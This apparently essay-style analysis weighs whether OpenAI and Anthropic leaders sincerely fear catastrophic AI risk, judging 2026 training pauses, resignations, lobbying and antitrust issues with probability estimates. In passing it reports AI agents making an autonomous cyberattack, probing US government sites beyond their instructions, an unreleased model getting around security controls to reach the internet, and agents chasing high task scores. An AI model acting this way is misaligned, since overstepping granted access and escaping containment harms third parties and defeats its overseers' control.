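OpenAI's two-week pause in August affected reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The company had reason for caution beyond the July attack, since tests suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might have "critical" hacking abilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major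 AI training run over cyber risks*.

The pause doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI much, since it released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause and its researchers were unusually productive in mid-August.

Any software company would stop to investigate if its product had attacked someone else's servers. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the agents had been seeking a high score on their task rather than pursuing a long-term scheme. A model that cheats to get a high score is a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix it. The pause should therefore raise the observer's estimate only from 50% to about 52%.

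Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause at the start of September. It had stopped some outside tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practice tasks) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed, but some environments remained suspended pending staff review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

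Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before going back to its old job. Even at $1 million each, the engineers' combined annual pay would be less than one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and the delay to new features probably cost the company more than that pay.

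The timing makes Anthropic's measures slightly better evidence of worry than OpenAI's. Anthropic began moving the engineers in April, before the July accidents, and paused the training several weeks before telling the public, so it earned no praise during the pause. But better security also protects trade secrets, and a company preparing a record share sale had good reason to avoid another accident. Nolan observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. An observer might reasonably move to 56% for Anthropic.

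Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Predictable rules would also make companies' beliefs easier to judge, because observers could compare what a company did with what it had said it would do.

### Coxon leaves ten weeks before the listing

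Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, ten weeks before its shares began trading. AI companies usually give employees their shares over several years, and people who leave early keep the shares they have earned but lose the rest. Coxon's holdings aren't public, but if he had been due $4 million in shares over the next two years, he would have given up all of it.

Coxon may have left because he was tired or already rich enough from his earlier job at OpenAI. He may also have expected fame or a better position elsewhere. But an unworried researcher could have left without telling the world that AI might kill everyone. As with Kokotajlo, the observer should be about 95% confident that Coxon was worried.

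Coxon's claim about his former colleagues is more useful. He could hear what they said in private, and Evan Hubinger, who kept his senior job, publicly agreed with him. Anthropic was about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars, so it is unlikely to have wanted its head of alignment science to endorse such a warning. If senior researchers are a little more than twice as likely to say such things when a company's staff are worried as when they aren't, an observer's confidence that Anthropic's senior researchers are worried should rise from 50% to about 70%. It should rise less for the executives who decide how fast the company goes.

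Resignations also change who is left at a company. If 60 of a company's 100 researchers are worried and 20 of those 60 resign, the share of worried researchers falls from 60% to 50%. If the company then speeds up, an observer may think its staff have become less worried, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### OpenAI stops training again

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Axios later linked the pause to an unreleased model that had got around security controls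 to reach the internet.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. It would therefore have begun around 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and barred internet access for training. If training resumed on 1 October, the public learned of it about three weeks later.

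Altman said the July attack was still the most serious event OpenAI had seen. If the company was now willing to stop after a less serious one, it may have become more worried. But one of the agencies involved was the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews companies' filings before they can sell shares to the public. OpenAI was planning to list, so it would have wanted to reassure the commission regardless of its views on extinction. OpenAI also lost less than two weeks of training. These facts justify moving to about 54%.

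Condon reported that President Trump, when asked about the dangers the same week, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI therefore had no reason to expect the government to make its rivals stop too.

### Why didn't the companies agree to pause together?

By mid-September, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, but they had not agreed on a joint pause. An observer might think this shows they didn't mean it, because if they all wanted to slow down and only their rivals stood in the way, they could have met and agreed to do so together.

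A joint pause is risky under US antitrust law because it could count as an illegal restriction of output, even if the companies meant well. People harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The companies had said they favored a slower pace but had not announced a joint pause. If such a suit can succeed, a company takes some legal risk even by offering to stop if others do, so the offer is slightly stronger evidence that the company believes in the danger than it looks.

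Suppose that without any legal obstacle, half of the groups of worried companies would agree on a pause, along with 5% of the groups of unworried ones. If an observer is 50% confident that a group is worried and then sees it fail to agree, that confidence should fall to 34%. Now suppose the law deters four out of five of the groups that would have agreed. Only 10% of worried groups and 1% of unworried ones then agree, and a failure to agree should lower the observer's confidence only to 48%.

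How companies respond to the antitrust obstacle may be more revealing. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The Associated Press reported that Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Both positions are compatible with worry, since a worried executive might want permission before signing anything or might think waiting for it would waste time. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

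A company could describe a specific joint pause to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. A favorable answer would not stop subscribers from suing, but it would make antitrust law harder to use as an excuse for not pausing. Companies may also jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown, since a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Antitrust law has never prevented a company from slowing down alone.

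### More than a thousand people call Anthropic unsafe

On 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares, critics published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized the statement, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause alone. It counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

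Critics mostly object to Anthropic's conduct, arguing that a company with better intentions than its rivals can still be unsafe if it takes the same risks. Anthropic had said publicly in September that self-improving AI was one of its two main worries, yet its investor filing described a business built on having AI take over the work of improving AI. It had also dropped its pause commitment just before the years when, by Amodei's own forecast, a pause might matter most.

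The signatures are almost no evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings, and the signers would probably disagree about that question. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark has campaigned for years about the danger of extinction, while Pinker has long argued that such fears are exaggerated, so they can hardly mean the same thing when they call Anthropic unsafe.

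Anthropic's fullest answer to such charges came 12 days later, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. Besides arguing that a careful company can improve the whole industry, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to serve its mission. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Amodei also repeated that Anthropic would not pause altogether, but this time he announced several steps it was taking on its own.

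### Six weeks, fourteen days and a hundred people

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improve its alignment, and that no accident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

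Anthropic also promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. It was moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had moved in recent months. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could better detect misuse, and this had postponed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

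Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would give up half its lead. If the delay also set its revenue back six weeks, and revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, the company would take in about $9 billion less over the following year. At least one rival was not waiting, since Google DeepMind had the day before credited a leap in its Gemini model to AI that helps improve itself.

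The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's estimated rate of progress. Weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even if a company working at twice its old pace stopped all work for six weeks, it would get as far in a year as it used to in about 92 weeks, and Anthropic did not stop all work.

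Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time the world would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. The project's model suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay, so the company can begin the late training run with better methods. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, the model predicts that AI would become able to do all AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

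Häggström (2026) was much less impressed in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thought slowing only to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, six 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

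These are good reasons to think the measures are inadequate, but weaker reasons to think Anthropic is unworried, because a company that fears AI but expects rivals to overtake it if it stops would also take only small steps alone. Anthropic waits 14 days by itself, and Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90. That is roughly how a company that accepts the replacement argument would act. But an unworried company might also call for such a law if it thought Congress would never pass it.

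The 14-day wait is particularly interesting because it responds to news that was frightening but good for business. In the weeks before the essay, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic promised to wait when an unworried company would normally use each new model to develop the next one immediately, although the promise was only for two weeks and as an experiment.

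### Was the delay real, and did it cost anything?

One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, which would make the delay a normal gap described as a pause. Another noted that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats. A third replied that a fake pause would be an egregious deception and that an insider would probably expose it.

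Another reader guessed that Anthropic could slow down because Chinese developers were falling behind, now that American companies had made it harder to train models on Claude's and ChatGPT's outputs. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down a little when its reason for racing weakened, as a company worried about catastrophic risk should. But Amodei still puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

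Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, adding about $190 billion to its market value. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* ("Anthropic jumps 16% even as it slows AI development"), reports one analysis that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. It also mentions bargain hunters, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Technology shares generally rose that day, with Alphabet up 7.4%. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and several cybersecurity companies rose by about 8% to 12%. Nobody can tell from one day's trading how much of Anthropic's gain, if any, came from the delay.

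What the delay shows about Anthropic's beliefs depends on what its leaders expected when they decided to delay. If they had thought investors would welcome a delay, they could have announced it before setting the share price and perhaps raised more money. Their waiting suggests they expected it to be unpopular. But the law also restricts what companies may say while selling shares, so they may have kept quiet on their lawyers' advice.

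Moving senior capabilities leads is probably the hardest part to explain as publicity, because a company that only wanted a headline could have moved 100 junior staff. But the move could also serve Anthropic's business, since stronger security protects it from thieves and competitors, and better alignment makes its models easier to sell. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could check whether those leads are still working on safety in the spring, and how the company used the computing power it had reserved for November.

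Suppose 35% of worried companies in Anthropic's position would take all these steps, compared with 15% of unworried ones. An observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic is worried should then be 70% confident. Someone who starts at the same 50% but thinks the publicity was worth more, and that 25% of unworried companies would do the same, should be only 58% confident.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become and shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. A company gives up much less by proposing limits than by delaying training, so their essay is weaker evidence that they believe in catastrophic risk. However, OpenAI had already stopped some of its training twice that year.

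### What did the companies ask lawmakers for?

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI without passing federal rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed this, and that September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law. OpenAI had urged the state to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. A single set of rules is cheaper to follow, and someone worried about AI could sincerely prefer one, but OpenAI's proposal would also have made California's rules easier to avoid.

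The difference is sharper in campaign spending. In August 2025 investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The group wanted one light national standard instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. Meta set up its own political groups to fight state restrictions.

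In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause alone, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A worried company that expected others to build AI anyway would make both decisions, although they look contradictory to many people. It would drop a limit that bound only itself and spend money to get limits that applied to everyone. An unworried company might also do both if it already took most of the required precautions and wanted to impose their cost on its rivals. The gift was also small for Anthropic, which later took in that much in less than three hours.

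Brockman's support for Leading the Future is mild evidence that he is unworried about catastrophic risk. Someone who feared AI would normally want states to be able to act while Congress did nothing. But he might also think that scattered state laws would slow American companies and help China without making the world safer. An observer who saw a 50% chance that Brockman is worried might lower it to about 43%. The observer should hardly change their estimate for OpenAI, because the donation was personal and not a company decision.

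Anthropic's record became slightly stronger evidence of worry in November. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A company has more to lose by supporting strict rules when they might become law. Weeks after the election, Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous training and releases. He also wrote that AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that a company should not escape liability merely by obeying those laws. Mowshowitz, who had attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, strongly agreed.

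Amodei's position on liability would expose Anthropic to expensive lawsuits. However, he was defending existing liability rather than asking for more. A company that expects new rules also has an interest in helping to write them. Anthropic's lobbying as a whole might move the observer's estimate to 60%.

### The record and how far it should move an observer

The events were not independent, so the percentages in the table should not be multiplied together. The July accidents led to the employees' letter, prompted the summer pauses and helped convince Amodei to call for pacing. Both companies also spent much of the year preparing to sell shares.

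| Event | What it cost | What else could explain it | Confidence that they are worried, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024: Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI | Put about $1.7 million in shares at risk | Objection to secrecy | Kokotajlo 95%, OpenAI's leaders 50% |
| 2025–2026: Anthropic supports safety laws | $20 million and some future costs | Burdening rivals, shaping the rules | 60% |
| 2025–2026: Brockman backs a group opposed to state laws | Part of his fortune | Preference for national rules, fear of China | Brockman 43%, OpenAI 50% |
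| February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Some trust | Belief that rivals would carry on | 43% |
| April 2026: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | About two months of general sales | Lawsuits, publicity, scarce computing power | 55% |
| July 2026: Employees sign the pacing letter | Almost nothing | Approval from employers and colleagues | Signers 67%, companies about 50% |
| Summer 2026: OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks of some training | Repairing a faulty product | 52% |
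| Summer 2026: Anthropic pauses some training and moves 150 engineers | Several weeks of some training, delayed features | Protecting secrets and the share sale | 56% |
| September 2026: Coxon leaves Anthropic and Hubinger agrees with him | Probably shares for Coxon, awkward publicity for Anthropic | Fatigue, fame, other plans | Coxon 95%, senior researchers 70% |
| September 2026: OpenAI pauses again | 11 days of some training | Reassuring regulators | 54% |
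| Autumn 2026: Companies reach no joint pause | Nothing | Antitrust law | 48% |
| November 2026: Critics call Anthropic unsafe | Some reputation | Signers disagree about the danger | 50% |
| November 2026: Anthropic delays pretraining, adds a 14-day wait and moves over 100 staff | Up to six weeks of its lead | A normal gap in training, publicity, protection from theft | 70% |
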